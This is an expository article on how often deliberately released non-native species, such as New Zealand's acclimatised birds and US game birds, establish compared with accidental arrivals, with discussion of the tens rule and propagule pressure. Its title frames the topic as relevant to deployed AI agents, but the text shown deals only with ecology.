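# How often deliberately introduced species establish compared with accidental arrivals, and what the comparison says about deployed AI agents

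## The steps from import to establishment, and the tens rule

A non-native species is one that lives where people have brought it, on purpose or by accident. Farmers carried rice out of Asia, maize out of Central America and wheat out of the Middle East, and people later moved game birds, sport fish, garden shrubs and insects meant to eat other insects. Other species travelled unnoticed in ballast water, sacks of seed and the soil of potted plants. Most newcomers of both kinds died out. Some founded self-sustaining populations, and a few of these do great damage to farms, waterways and native wildlife.

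Human intent may help explain why some introduced species establish and others die out. Someone who releases a bird on purpose has usually picked a species likely to do well, releases more than a pair, tries again after a failure and may put out food. A beetle in a shipping crate has none of these advantages. If such help matters, deliberately introduced species should establish more often than accidental ones, and more often than the one in ten predicted for introduced species in general by the tens rule, a well-known rule of thumb. The comparison is also relevant to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Companies deploy them on purpose, in very large numbers, and continue to support them afterwards, so any lesson for them from non-native species probably comes from deliberate introductions rather than accidental ones.

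### The stages

The ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out the stages in 1996. An *imported* species has entered a country but is still in a garden, farm, cage or cargo hold. An *introduced* species is living in the wild outside its native range, whether or not it lasts. A *casual* species is an introduced species that cannot replace its numbers and disappears unless more individuals keep arriving. An *established* species (botanists also say *naturalized*) has a wild population that sustains itself. A *pest*, in this scheme, is an established species that does economic harm.

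An established population need not be widespread or growing fast, according to the US National Academies' *Establishment* (2002), a chapter on how plants, insects and pathogens settle in new places; it only has to survive the conditions there. But it must do so without continued introductions. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, describes species too weak to compete with native ones, which persist only while people keep adding seeds or animals. Such a population can be mistaken for an established one unless someone tests whether it survives without these additions.

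The last step, becoming a pest, is the least clearly defined. Jonathan Jeschke and Petr Pyšek, in a chapter of *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018), object that harm is not really a stage, because a parasite or pathogen can do damage directly after it arrives. The word "invasive" is also used inconsistently. Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues (2024) note in *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* that the Convention on Biological Diversity includes a threat to biodiversity in its definition, while other authors mean only that a species spreads. It is clearer to keep "invasive" for established species that have spread widely and to say "harmful" when harm is meant.

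### The tens rule

The tens rule puts a number on each step. About 10% of imported species turn up in the wild, about 10% of those establish, and about 10% of the established ones become pests. Williamson read "10%" loosely, as anything from 5% to 20%. That sounds like a small allowance, but it compounds over three steps:

| Starting point | Share passing each step | In the wild | Established | Pests |
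|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 imported species | 10% | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 imported species | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 imported species | 20% | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| 1,000 species released on purpose | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The bottom row matters most for comparing deliberate with accidental introductions. Species released on purpose skip the escape step. If the odds at every later step are the same, 100 of 1,000 released species establish, against 10 of 1,000 imported species. The tenfold gap arises only because one count starts at release and the other at import. A success rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is a share of species imported or species introduced.

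Williamson and K. C. Brown proposed the rule in 1986, in an analysis of British invasions, and British plants fit it adequately. The figure has no theoretical basis. According to Jeschke and Pyšek, it was "simply picked", on the idea that most non-native species fail or have little effect. Ecologists nevertheless extended the rule to genetically modified organisms, and in a survey of more than 350 experts it was the seventh best known of 33 invasion hypotheses. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* (2026) still lists it as one of several hypotheses about establishment.

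The tens rule has held up poorly when tested. Jeschke and Pyšek pooled 102 tests from 65 publications and found that, on average, more than 40% of introduced species had established, over four times the predicted share. They proposed replacing the rule with 25% per step for plants and invertebrates and 50% for vertebrates, though records that leave out failed introductions push such averages up. One in ten is best treated as a familiar reference line, and a group of species that exceeds it did not necessarily have an unusual advantage.

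Williamson and Fitter themselves reported a figure for insects that did not fit the tens rule. The National Academies, drawing on their 1996 paper, give an establishment rate of about 10% for non-native insects in general and about 33% for those that specialists had carefully selected and released as biological control agents (natural enemies of a pest). Despite this selection, about two in three of the chosen insects fail to establish. For weed control, Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, describe how specialists collect the weed's natural enemies abroad, import and rear them, test which plants they attack, and release them only with official approval.

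### Four routes into the wild

The terms "deliberate" and "accidental" are too coarse for some of the records. Ecologists commonly distinguish between the routes by which a species reaches the wild, and four of those routes are relevant here.

- **Release.** People put the species into the wild on purpose, as entomologists did with the leaf beetle *Galerucella calmariensis*, an enemy of the weed purple loosestrife.
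- **Escape.** The species spreads from cultivation or captivity. Kudzu, which people brought in as an ornamental plant, now blankets trees and shrubs in the southeastern United States.
- **Contaminant.** The species travels unnoticed in a traded good, like weed seeds in a consignment of crop seed.
- **Stowaway.** The species travels on a vehicle or vessel. Brown tree snakes occasionally reach Honolulu in the wheel wells and cargo bays of planes from Guam, according to the National Academies' *Nature and Human Society* (1997).

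Escaped garden plants are hard to classify as deliberate or accidental introductions. People chose, bought and watered them, so they had much of the help that a released animal gets, but nobody decided that they should live in the wild. Whether they count as deliberate depends on whether the question is about their import or their escape.

The routes also carry different kinds of organism. According to the Ecological Society of America (ESA), most invasive vertebrates, chiefly fish, mammals and birds, were introduced deliberately, whereas most invasive insects probably came by accident. Exceptions include rats and sea lampreys, which arrived by accident, and bumblebees, which were deliberately introduced to New Zealand. Still, comparing all deliberate introductions with all accidental ones largely means comparing birds and mammals with insects, and vertebrates might establish more often for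 reasons unrelated to intent. Comparisons within one group, such as released insects against insects that came in cargo, are much more informative.

### Propagule pressure

A propagule is anything that can start a population, such as a seed, a spore or a pregnant female. *Propagule pressure* is the number of individuals that people introduce, which depends on the size of each release and the number of releases. Pearson describes its influence on establishment as strong enough to overwhelm the resistance of native species.

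The basic arithmetic is short. Let *e* be the chance that one individual founds a lasting line of descendants. Its chance of failing is then 1 − *e*. If *N* individuals arrive, and the fate of each is independent of the fate of the rest, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *e*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The species establishes if at least one succeeds, so

P(establishment) = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*

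If *e* = 0.02, a single individual has a 2% chance, ten together have an 18% chance, and a hundred have an 87% chance. A large group can thus be likely to succeed even when each individual in it is very unlikely to. Each additional individual also adds less than the one before. The first ten add 18 percentage points, while another ten on top of a hundred add a little over two.

The National Academies give a related calculation for the risk of dying out. Suppose each member of a small population has a 0.20 chance of surviving to breed. With 10 members, the chance that all of them die before breeding is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With 50 members, it is below 0.002%. The 11% is the risk for a single year, so a population that stays at 10 has about a 68% chance of dying out within ten years. Newcomers therefore have to grow quickly to a number that bad luck alone is unlikely to wipe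 out.

The formula assumes independence, which real animals and plants violate in at least two ways. One is the *Allee effect*, in which individuals do worse when there are few of them. If the effect is strong, a population below some threshold size dies out. For example, when parasitic wasps released against leaf-feeding insects disperse, females can fail to find mates. In species whose unmated females produce only sons, the next generation then has too few females. In a species with an Allee effect, *e* rises with *N* instead of staying fixed, so small releases do worse than the formula predicts.

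The other violation occurs when a drought or hard frost hits all the newcomers in one place at once. A hundred individuals in a single valley then give the species far fewer than a hundred independent chances to establish.

These two problems call for opposite tactics. The ecologist Fritzi Grevstad, whose work the National Academies summarise, simulated releases of biological control insects. Where there was an Allee effect and conditions were fairly steady, one large release gave the best chance of establishment. Where conditions varied widely from year to year, many small releases did better, since some of them would avoid the bad years. The total number of individuals released doesn't show this difference, so two species with the same total may have had quite different chances of establishing.

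Field records, though patchy, support the idea that larger releases are more likely to establish. Among game birds on the island of Hawaiʻi, Moulton, Miller and Tillman (2001), in *Patterns of Success Among Introduced Birds in the Hawaiian Islands*, found that people had introduced the successful species in significantly larger numbers than the unsuccessful ones. Small releases of birds seem to succeed less often than the literature once implied. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed* traced 23 reported successes from fewer than 30 birds back to their sources and found strong support for only two. One was the canary on Midway, where 11 to 14 birds released in 1910 gave rise to a population that is now common. People had cleared the island of cats beforehand and fed the birds for years, so even this case overstates how well small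 releases do unaided.

Some insects need far fewer individuals to establish. *Successful Biological Invasion despite a Severe Genetic Load* describes a single pregnant *Galerucella* female whose descendants persisted in the field for at least five years. The value of *e* evidently differs a great deal between species, so a number of individuals that is far too small for one species may be plenty for another.

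### Rate per release and rate per species

When a species is released repeatedly, its success rate also depends on whether researchers count releases or species. Suppose each release has a 10% chance of founding a lasting population, and people try in ten separate places. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%, so the species has a 65% chance of establishing somewhere. A researcher who counts releases will correctly report a success rate of 10%, while one who counts species, scoring each as a success if it established anywhere, will correctly report something near 65%.

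By the count that Suckling and Sforza use, people deliberately released 365 species of weed control agents during the twentieth century, in 1,120 releases across 75 countries, or about three releases per species. If each release has an independent 10% chance of success, three releases give a species a 27% chance of establishing at least once. Some of the apparent advantage of deliberately introduced species could therefore come from repeated releases, even if no single release is more likely to succeed than an accidental arrival.

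Jeschke and Pyšek point out that a later study of the same species in the same region will usually find more of them established, because there have been more introductions in between. They add that a larger area also helps, since a species is more likely to find a suitable spot somewhere in the United States than somewhere in Liechtenstein. Garden plants in Hawaii show how large the effect of time may be. Schmidt and Drake (2011), in *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders*, counted 7,866 ornamental species that people had cultivated there between 1840 and 1999. Two steps of the tens rule would leave about 79 of them established, but 420 (5.3%) were. Among the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, 31% had naturalized. A success rate is therefore incomplete without a date, although these figures cannot separate the effect of having longer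 to multiply from that of being planted more often.

The 65% is roughly an upper limit, because it treats every failure as bad luck. If instead one species in ten suits the new climate and always establishes, while the other nine never can, the rate per release is still 10%, but the rate per species is also 10%, however often people try. The tenth release of a tropical bird in a cold country fails for the same reason as the first. Real groups of species fall between these cases, so how much repeated releases help depends on how many failures are due to bad luck and how many to a mismatch between the species and the place.

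Accidental arrivals also happen repeatedly. The same weed may come in with grain shipments year after year, and thousands of plant-eating insects from abroad reach the United States annually. Most of these arrivals go unrecorded. Researchers can sometimes count the releases of a bird species and calculate an establishment rate per release, but they usually don't know how many times a stowaway beetle has arrived. Often they can only compare species with species, so the result also reflects any difference in the number of attempts.

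## Birds released by acclimatisation societies in New Zealand

Unlike most non-native populations, New Zealand's introduced birds have records of how many individuals people released. From the 1860s, settlers there formed acclimatisation societies, regional clubs that imported foreign animals and plants to establish them in the wild. The clubs kept minutes, cashbooks and annual reports. The nearest large landmass is some 2,000 kilometres away, so the birds had to come by ship, and newspapers reported the arrivals. These sources include no accidental arrivals for comparison, but researchers can use them to follow species that people chose, released repeatedly and looked after, from their purchase to their success or failure in the wild.

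The earliest imports were private and haphazard, according to Te Ara, New Zealand's national encyclopedia. Auckland settlers founded an acclimatisation society in 1861, which lapsed during the Waikato war and restarted in 1867. Canterbury's society followed in 1864. Canterbury Museum's *Acclimatisation or Assassination?* recounts that two months earlier, a settler named Mark Pringle Stoddart had complained to a newspaper about the country's "intense want of animal life".

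Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn (2015), in *How the Yellowhammer became a Kiwi*, found that the societies imported small birds mainly to eat insect pests, above all army worms and black field crickets. Homesickness was a minor motive. Native birds were retreating as settlers cleared their habitat. In 1868 the Canterbury society refused to import any animal that was not useful to people. Members included the governor, a prime minister, two botanists and a geologist, but they were not experts on birds. They thought the yellowhammer, a yellow-headed bunting, lived almost entirely on insects, though British farmers had long known that it mainly eats grain. They took more than 15 years to correct the mistake. The societies therefore chose species deliberately but without expertise, and more for their usefulness than for their likelihood of establishing.

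### Buying, shipping and releasing the birds

The societies advertised in English newspapers, paid agents in London and hired bird dealers. According to Te Ara, importers chose species partly by how cheaply a ship's captain could get them and whether they would survive the voyage. Many committee members had links with shipping agents, so transport was often cheap or free. The cages stood on deck, and the societies counted a voyage as a success if more than a quarter of the animals lived.

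*Lasting the distance* (Pipek, Blackburn and colleagues, 2020) identified 122 ships that carried songbirds from Europe to New Zealand between 1850 and 1885. For the 37 with usable survival figures, the median survival rate was 28%. Every bird on the *Berar* died in 1865, while 78% of those on the *Tintern Abbey* survived in 1875. Birds died from cold, hunger and contaminated water, some drowned when waves washed over the deck, and hungry passengers on one ship reportedly ate the waterfowl.

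The length of the voyage, the season, and a species' size and diet made no detectable difference to survival. The odds of survival rose by about 12% a year, and better care seems to have been the main reason. Richard Bills, a bird fancier from Brighton, or his son Henry accompanied several of the best shipments, and birds in their charge survived significantly better than birds on other ships that sailed in the same years. The societies didn't assign the Billses to ships at random, so better organisation of the shipments that hired them may explain some of the difference. Still, this difference is the clearest sign in the New Zealand records that looking after animals improved their chances, although the benefit came before release.

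Some larger birds stayed in aviaries after arrival until their clipped wing feathers had regrown. Richard Bills insisted on freeing many birds in one place and letting them spread, and the Otago and Canterbury societies adopted his method. In 1875, under Henry, the Canterbury society instead sold birds to subscribers, who had to buy at least three pairs and free them within the region. By law, anyone who then shot an introduced songbird risked a fine, and settlers killed native falcons and moreporks (small owls) to stop them from preying on the released birds. It is unclear how much these measures helped, because Europeans had also brought cats and ship rats, and the rats attacked yellowhammers even in trees.

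Not all birds that survived the voyage were released. In 1880 the *Waimate* brought Canterbury a cargo that the society hadn't ordered, including 107 bramblings, a kind of finch. This was probably more bramblings than the seven other known shipments combined, and enough for many bird species to establish. The society refused them, and the species never established. A researcher who counted imported birds would wrongly record this shipment as a large failed introduction.

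### A species that established: the yellowhammer

Pipek and colleagues traced yellowhammers on 25 ships, nearly all from London or nearby Gravesend. About half of the birds survived the voyage on the 11 ships with complete figures, and roughly 700 reached New Zealand. Outcomes after arrival varied by region.

The Otago society released 8 yellowhammers in 1868 and 31 in 1871. Bills had collected all 39 around Brighton, and by 1874 people were seeing large numbers of yellowhammers at the second release site. The Auckland society released more than 300, most of them in 1871. In August of that year it declared the species established and told its London agent to send no more, though a few shipments still arrived over the following months.

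A private importer landed two yellowhammers in Canterbury in 1864, and the acclimatisation society there imported seven more by 1868. By March 1870 flocks were visiting the society's garden, and later that year its secretary listed the yellowhammer among the successfully acclimatised species. Another 34 birds came in 1873 and 180 in 1875. About 96% of the roughly 220 yellowhammers that Canterbury is known to have received for release therefore arrived after the species had apparently established. Nine birds would be a very small founding group, and unrecorded private imports may have added to it. Even so, the total of 220 is clearly a poor measure of how many birds the species needed to establish.

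New Zealand suited the yellowhammer. The climate resembles Britain's, and settlers were turning forest into the farmland where yellowhammers live. By the 1900s they had spread throughout the country. Farmers had complained about the birds since the 1860s, and from 1880 people killed them in large numbers by paying for their heads and scattering poisoned grain. In 1902 the government declared the yellowhammer an injurious bird. It now lives at about three times its density in similar British habitats.

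### A species that failed: the robin

The European robin was also imported repeatedly but never established. It travelled on 29 of the known shipments, according to Pipek and colleagues, and importers were still trying in 1899. The newspaper article *Wild Life in New Zealand* lists five societies that brought robins out between 1862 and 1886, of which only Otago's "made a big effort". In 1885 a Mr R. Bills imported 80 robins for Otago. The society freed 40 of them at West Taieri, and private buyers took the rest. Not every shipment, therefore, was a serious attempt to establish the species.

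Robins died at an unusually high rate at sea, so the survivors may have been in poor condition at release. That can't be the whole explanation, because house sparrows also travelled badly and still spread across the country. Another story was that dealers had sent only males. George Malcolm Thomson, the naturalist whose 1922 book became the standard record of New Zealand introductions, repeated it but doubted it, and robins are hard to sex.

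Otago's two efforts were about the same size, with 39 yellowhammers released in two batches and 40 robins in one. We can't tell from one pair of cases why the yellowhammers spread and the robins vanished, but a species could clearly be wanted, shipped repeatedly and protected by law and still fail to establish.

### How often releases succeeded

*Causes of exotic bird establishment across oceanic islands* (Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues, 2005) gives the usual summary figures, taken from the same researchers' earlier work: 35% of bird releases succeeded in New Zealand and 56% in Hawaii. These are shares of releases, not of species, and a single "release" in a historical database often combines several. The compilers may have added up all the birds of one species freed in one place over many years, then scored the total once as a success or failure.

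A database with 832 such records gives similar results. In *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, Moulton and Cropper (2019) count 93 successes among its 231 New Zealand records (40%) and 36 among its 68 records for Hawaii (53%). A rate per species can be estimated from a 2006 review by Duncan, Blackburn and Cassey, which puts the number of bird species introduced to New Zealand at 120 and lists an earlier analysis covering 34 established species. The number of species imported is much less certain. In his 1915 newspaper column *Nature Notes*, Thomson thought it was probably 300 or more, many of them imported only as cage birds.

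| What is counted, New Zealand | Total | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species imported (Thomson's estimate) | 300 or more | 34 | 11% or less |
| Species introduced | 120 | 34 | 28% |
| Releases (Cassey and colleagues) | – | – | 35% |
| Release records (Moulton and Cropper) | 231 | 93 | 40% |

The same history thus gives establishment rates from about one in ten to four in ten. Among introduced species, New Zealand's birds established almost three times as often as the tens rule predicts. But Jeschke and Pyšek's average for introduced species in general was above 40%, so these birds don't stand out from other species with written records, and their success may not be a benefit of choice and care.

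The rate per species is lower than the rate per release, although repeated attempts should normally make it higher. This can happen when a few species with many releases account for the successes. For example, if ten species are each released once and fail, while two species are each released five times and succeed every time, half the releases succeed but only one species in six does. New Zealand's figures come from different compilations, which may partly explain the gap of several percentage points. If the gap is real, either frequent release helped species to establish or people kept releasing the species that were doing well.

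The number of birds released doesn't obviously explain why Hawaii's rate is higher, since Cassey and colleagues note that the average per species was similar in the two places. They also note that differences in the kinds of bird released don't account for the gap. Predators might explain it, because the same researchers found, in an analysis of up to 41 oceanic islands and archipelagos, that bird introductions failed more often where people had introduced more species of predatory mammal. Failures that went unrecorded in Hawaii could also have raised its rate.

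### Did large releases cause success?

Three analyses in the 1990s linked the establishment of New Zealand's introduced birds to the number released. Veltman and colleagues (1996) used 79 species and Green (1997) used 47, and both concluded that this number was the main influence on whether a species established. Duncan (1997) studied 42 songbird species and concluded that differences in release effort alone could produce the patterns of success. The analyses are less independent than they look, because Veltman and colleagues relied directly on Thomson's book and Green used later works that drew on it.

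Cassey and colleagues' island study gives an idea of how large the effect might be. Their best model covered 30 islands and archipelagos and also allowed for predators. Compared with introductions of more than 100 birds, the odds of success were about one twenty-second as high for introductions of up to 10 birds and about a fifth as high for 11 to 100. *Lessons from the establishment of exotic species* (2005), which pooled regional bird studies, likewise found that features of the introduction, such as the number of birds released, were the most consistent predictors of success.

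Moulton and Cropper reject the conclusion that the number of birds released is the main cause of success. They argue that success may instead cause the higher totals, because people keep releasing a species that is already succeeding, perhaps to control insects or please hunters. Ecologists call this the Franklin Delano Roosevelt effect. They also argue that the historical counts are too inaccurate to support the conclusion, and that their reanalysis of the 832 records shows no reliable relationship between the number released and success.

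#### Releases after establishment

The yellowhammers support the first objection. Almost all the birds in Canterbury's total were imported after the flocks appeared. Auckland, however, cancelled its orders once the species had established, which would make a successful species' total smaller. The bias therefore need not always be towards larger totals.

Species that people released only once provide the best test, because later additions cannot have inflated their totals. *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, a 2020 reply to Moulton and Cropper in the same journal, cites such a test. Blackburn and colleagues had found in 2013 that, among birds with a single release, larger numbers predicted success. The relationship also held for birds with several releases after they adjusted for the number of releases. The Franklin Delano Roosevelt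 effect probably distorts some totals, as Canterbury's figures suggest, but it cannot account for the single-release result.

#### Errors in the counts

Thomson's book contains errors. It omits the *Tintern Abbey* shipment, because Canterbury's accounts were under audit that year and the society's report appeared only in a newspaper. Without newspapers, the count of yellowhammers introduced by Canterbury would be 35 instead of at least 219. Thomson also dated Nelson's first yellowhammers to 1862, two years before the first known ship carrying them arrived there.

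But some corrections added errors. In 2014 Moulton and other colleagues reported that Thomson had left out 1,799 birds released by the Otago society. In *A clarification of the origins of birds released by the Otago Acclimatisation Society*, Pipek, Pyšek and Blackburn (2015) went back to the society's papers and found that trappers had caught at least 807 of these birds in Otago. The society had also sent 773 to other regions or abroad. At most 425 could have come to Otago from elsewhere, and even these were probably local. For example, all 154 starlings in the 1876 figures came from a local population, and the skylarks of 1877 were most likely descendants of 100 that a Mr Bills had caught in Nelson four years earlier.

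Moving birds trapped within New Zealand could help a species spread, but it could not have helped the species establish where the birds were caught. A later archival study of starlings found that people imported a little over 600 to New Zealand, but the total rises to 2,200 when birds moved within the country are included.

Counting locally trapped birds as imports is a worse error than random mistakes in the counts, which usually make a relationship look weaker. It adds numbers only to successful species, because species that had died out could not be trapped, and so it creates the illusion that Moulton and Cropper warn about. Thomson generally left these birds out. The objection that the counts are unreliable therefore holds for individual species and careless compilations, but the known errors don't show that the overall relationship is false.

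#### The 832 records

Moulton and Cropper reasoned that the number of birds released should matter most in the smallest releases. They found no trend in the 227 records of releases of 2 to 10 birds. Pairs succeeded in 18 of 67 cases (27%) and groups of ten in 4 of 17 (24%). The 2020 reply argues that success typically follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the low end, so such a narrow range would reveal little. In its analysis of releases of 2 to 49 birds, larger releases succeeded more often.

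There is another reason to distrust the flat trend. If each bird had the same independent chance, a 27% success rate for pairs would imply about 79% for groups of ten. So a flat trend means that either the chances differed greatly between species and places, or some releases recorded as pairs involved more birds than the records show. The second is a serious possibility. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed* has two well-supported cases, canaries on Midway and 20 to 24 tree sparrows in St. Louis, and both began with more than ten birds. Faults in the records, which Moulton and Cropper themselves emphasise, are especially likely to distort a test that depends on tiny releases.

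Their second analysis used all 832 records, sorted into 38 classes by number released. The classes held anywhere from 4 to 227 records each. Regrouping their counts into four broad classes makes the pattern easier to see:

| Birds released | Records | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | 227 | 64 | 28% |
| 11–100 | 308 | 105 | 34% |
| 101–1,000 | 202 | 104 | 51% |
| More than 1,000 | 95 | 38 | 40% |

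Success rises with the number of birds released up to about 1,000, then falls. Moulton and Cropper fitted a line through the 38 classes and got a slope of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero. The 2020 reply refits the same classes, weighting each by its number of records, and gets a slope of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.06. Using the 832 records individually raises the slope to 0.33, and allowing for differences between groups of birds and between locations raises it to 0.96.

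These slopes measure the change in the logarithm of the odds of success for each tenfold increase in birds released. If a release of 10 birds has a 25% chance of success, a release of 1,000 has a 39% chance with a slope of 0.33 and a 69% chance with a slope of 0.96. The estimate grows because game birds tended to be released in very large numbers but still had a low success rate, so a comparison that mixes them with songbirds greatly understates the benefit of larger releases within each group. This probably also explains the dip in the last row of the table.

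Moulton and Cropper also ran a regression on the individual records and found a significant positive slope. They set it aside because the records mix species, places and periods. That was a reasonable worry, but the model in the reply accounts for species and place and gives a stronger relationship. Their claim that the database gives no support for an effect of the number of birds released therefore does not hold.

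#### Species and place

Their broader argument, that introductions fail for many reasons, holds up much better. Moulton and Cropper (2014), in *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand*, compared nineteenth-century songbird releases in New Zealand with those in Australia and the United States, including 13 species released in all three countries. Success rates differed significantly by country and were lowest in the United States.

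The 2020 reply accepts that species and place matter. It cites a 2019 global analysis of birds in which features of the location together explained the most variation in outcomes, though the number of birds released was the strongest single factor. In the reply's own model, the number released accounts for about 12% of the variation, while number, type of bird and location together account for 48%. Large releases made establishment more likely, but even a large flock was likely to fail in an unsuitable place.

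## Game birds and sport fish stocked by governments

New Zealand's acclimatisation societies had picked species for their usefulness and price, but the United States government tried to match birds to suitable places before releasing them. Its Foreign Game Investigation Program, which ran from 1948 to 1970, sent biologists overseas to look for game birds whose native climate and habitat resembled particular parts of the United States. Most of the program's species disappeared, so expert selection and large, repeated releases were not enough to establish them.

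### How the programme chose its birds

*Red Junglefowl Introductions in the Southeastern United States* (Condon, Brisbin and Chandler, 2019) traces the programme to the mid-1940s. American hunters wanted new species, and state game commissioners feared that the public would release foreign animals without control. The commissioners' association asked the US Fish and Wildlife Service to take charge, and it hired the biologist Gardiner Bump to lead the work.

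In *Foreign Game Introductions into the Southeast*, a talk to game officials, Bump rejected the "hit and miss" method of scattering an unstudied species over a wide area and hoping that some would thrive. He wanted birds that already lived in large numbers in a climate and habitat like those of the release area. They also had to breed fast, resist predators, withstand heavy hunting, carry little disease and leave crops and native game mostly alone.

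Biologists started with a region where game was scarce, listed its features, searched for similar habitat abroad and studied the birds living there. If a state wanted one of these species, the programme collected, quarantined and shipped birds over several years. Bump advised states to release each species for at least three years and then monitor it for at least five or six more.

By 1968 the programme had recommended 26 species or subspecies for trial and dropped more than 150 others (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 1968, *"Foreign Game Investigation" Booklet Issued by Sport Fisheries and Wildlife*). About one candidate in seven passed, which made the selection much stricter than any acclimatisation society's.

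### How many established

Most of the releases took place between 1960 and 1970. Condon and colleagues count more than 340,000 birds of 24 kinds (species, subspecies and hybrids) released in at least 27 states and Guam. The average was about 14,000 per kind, compared with the about 220 yellowhammers the Canterbury society received.

Seven species established, five of them in Hawaii: the black, gray and Erckel's francolins (relatives of the partridge), the chestnut-bellied sandgrouse and the kalij pheasant. Only the Himalayan snowcock and the Japanese green pheasant established on the North American continent.

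Seven of the 24 kinds established, or 29%, which is almost the same as the 28% of species that established in New Zealand and below the 39–44% that Condon and colleagues give for introduced bird species worldwide. The comparison is rough, because the 24 kinds include subspecies and hybrids, and game birds tend to establish at low rates wherever people release them. Even so, introductions that followed years of fieldwork abroad did not clearly succeed more often than those made by nineteenth-century amateurs.

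The programme's own forecasts were not much better. Its 1968 booklet listed eight kinds of bird as promising. Three of them, the green pheasant and the black and gray francolins, became established. Four were forms of the common pheasant and the chukar partridge, species already living wild in the United States. The eighth, the Chinese bamboo partridge, is not among the seven successes. Four of those seven, including the snowcock, were not on the list.

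*Patterns of success in game bird introductions in the United States* (Moulton, Cropper and colleagues, 2016) gives another count, limited to the pheasant family, which includes partridges and francolins. Of the 17 species examined, 13 failed in every state where people released them. The other four were the chukar, the common pheasant, the grey partridge and the Himalayan snowcock (Smith, Cropper and Moulton, 2021, *A quantitative assessment of site-level factors in influencing Chukar introduction outcomes*). These four do not include the francolins established in Hawaii, so the count apparently leaves out that state.

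Four of the 17 species established (24%), but even this rate overstates the programme's success. Bump had already cited three of the four, the pheasant, the chukar and the grey partridge (which he called the Hungarian partridge), as successful introductions in his talk, which he gave before most of the releases. Excluding those three, one species out of 14 established.

| What is counted | Total | Established | Success rate |
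|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of bird released, including in Hawaii | 24 | 7 | 29% |
| Species of the pheasant family | 17 | 4 | 24% |
| The same, without three species that had already established | 14 | 1 | 7% |
| States where people tried the chukar | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| Sites where states released red junglefowl | 52 | 0 | 0% |

The rate can therefore be well above or somewhat below the tens rule's one in ten, depending on whether it includes Hawaii and species that had established earlier. Condon and colleagues treat the green pheasant as a species, but Banks (1981), in *Summary of Foreign Game Bird Liberations, 1969-78*, classes it as a form of the common pheasant, which would make the snowcock the programme's only new species on the continent.

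Poor monitoring makes all these figures less certain. The federal programme closed in 1970, partly because so few birds survived and partly because ecologists had begun to question such introductions. States went on releasing their remaining stock for several years. Banks asked them for results and got the impression that there was "regrettably little follow-up". In one of the better-recorded releases, Alabama freed 80 red-winged tinamous, South American ground birds, in 1970. Observers saw a brood of four young, but all the birds had disappeared by the second year. A single check in the first summer might have wrongly suggested that the release was succeeding.

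### The red junglefowl

The red junglefowl, the wild ancestor of the chicken, is the programme's best-documented failure. Bump's team thought it would be challenging to hunt, good to eat and unlikely to harm crops. They hired trappers in northern India to collect eggs and chicks, mostly well away from villages to avoid birds that were part domestic chicken. Hens hatched the eggs, and the team raised the chicks in homemade brooders. By 1961 the programme had supplied 117 birds to American states, whose game farms bred about 10,000 more.

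Eight states released at least 9,700 red junglefowl between 1961 and 1971, at 52 or more sites. The median release was 67 birds. Populations lasted for some time at only two sites. One, on Avery Island in Louisiana, disappeared in the early 1990s, possibly after a storm. The other, near Fitzgerald in Georgia, stayed fairly wild until about 1980 and then interbred with domestic chickens.

The junglefowl must have faced a problem common to most of the 52 sites, because bad luck alone cannot explain their failure at every one. If they had had an independent 10% chance of founding a lasting population at each site, the chance of failing at all 52 would have been 0.9^52, or about 0.4%.

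A poor climate match probably does not explain why the junglefowl releases failed. Of the 52 counties where states released the birds, 36 lay in areas that Bump and a colleague had rated an excellent or fair-to-good match for the species' native climate. The birds also produced broods at 12 or more sites. But five states reported that the birds scattered widely and quickly, some travelling 5 to 16 kilometres. Condon and colleagues think that most of them died in unfamiliar country, probably from predators. Bump's team had matched the climate of whole regions but paid less attention to the habitat at each release site.

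Bump had recommended "gentle" releases, in which keepers hold the birds in a pen at the site for a while, then open it and continue to provide food and water. States mostly ignored this advice, releasing the birds straight into the wild 58 times and using the gentle method 19 times. The method is unclear for another 22 releases. Both populations that lasted for years began with gentle releases. If the method made no difference, the chance of both successes coming from the 19 gentle releases among the 77 classified ones would be about 6%. This is suggestive but weak evidence that care after release helped, and neither population eventually survived in the wild.

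Care before release may even have hurt the birds' chances of establishing. Game farms bred thousands of birds from 117, but the young had never had to find food or avoid a predator, so they could be much less likely to establish than the same number of wild adults.

### Pheasants and chukars

The common (ring-necked) pheasant was established long before the federal programme began. Audubon's *Unwelcome by Some, the Ring-necked Pheasant Is an American Success Story* recounts that George Washington released pheasants at his Virginia estate, but most histories date the first successful introduction to the early 1880s. Owen Denny, the US consul general in Shanghai, noticed that the birds thrived in open country nearby. He guessed that they would suit his home state of Oregon and sent several shipments to the Willamette Valley, where they established and spread. Bump later tried to match birds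 to places in much the same way, but had far less success despite doing far more research.

Chukars are partridges from dry, rocky uplands in Eurasia. *A machine learning approach to managing game bird introductions* (Smith, Cropper and Moulton, 2025) reports attempts to introduce them in at least 42 of the 48 contiguous US states. Self-sustaining populations now live in ten, all in the West. Counted by species, the chukar is a clear success, but it failed to establish in about three-quarters of the states where it was introduced.

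Minnesota released 85,000 chukars, Wisconsin 43,013 and New Mexico 31,000, but none of these releases founded a lasting population, so a shortage of birds does not explain the failures. Washington State released far fewer, a little over 5,800 across 24 counties between 1938 and 1951. The birds did best in the dry eastern counties, which resemble their native range, and died out quickly in the damp country west of the Cascade mountains. The outcome was unclear in eight counties.

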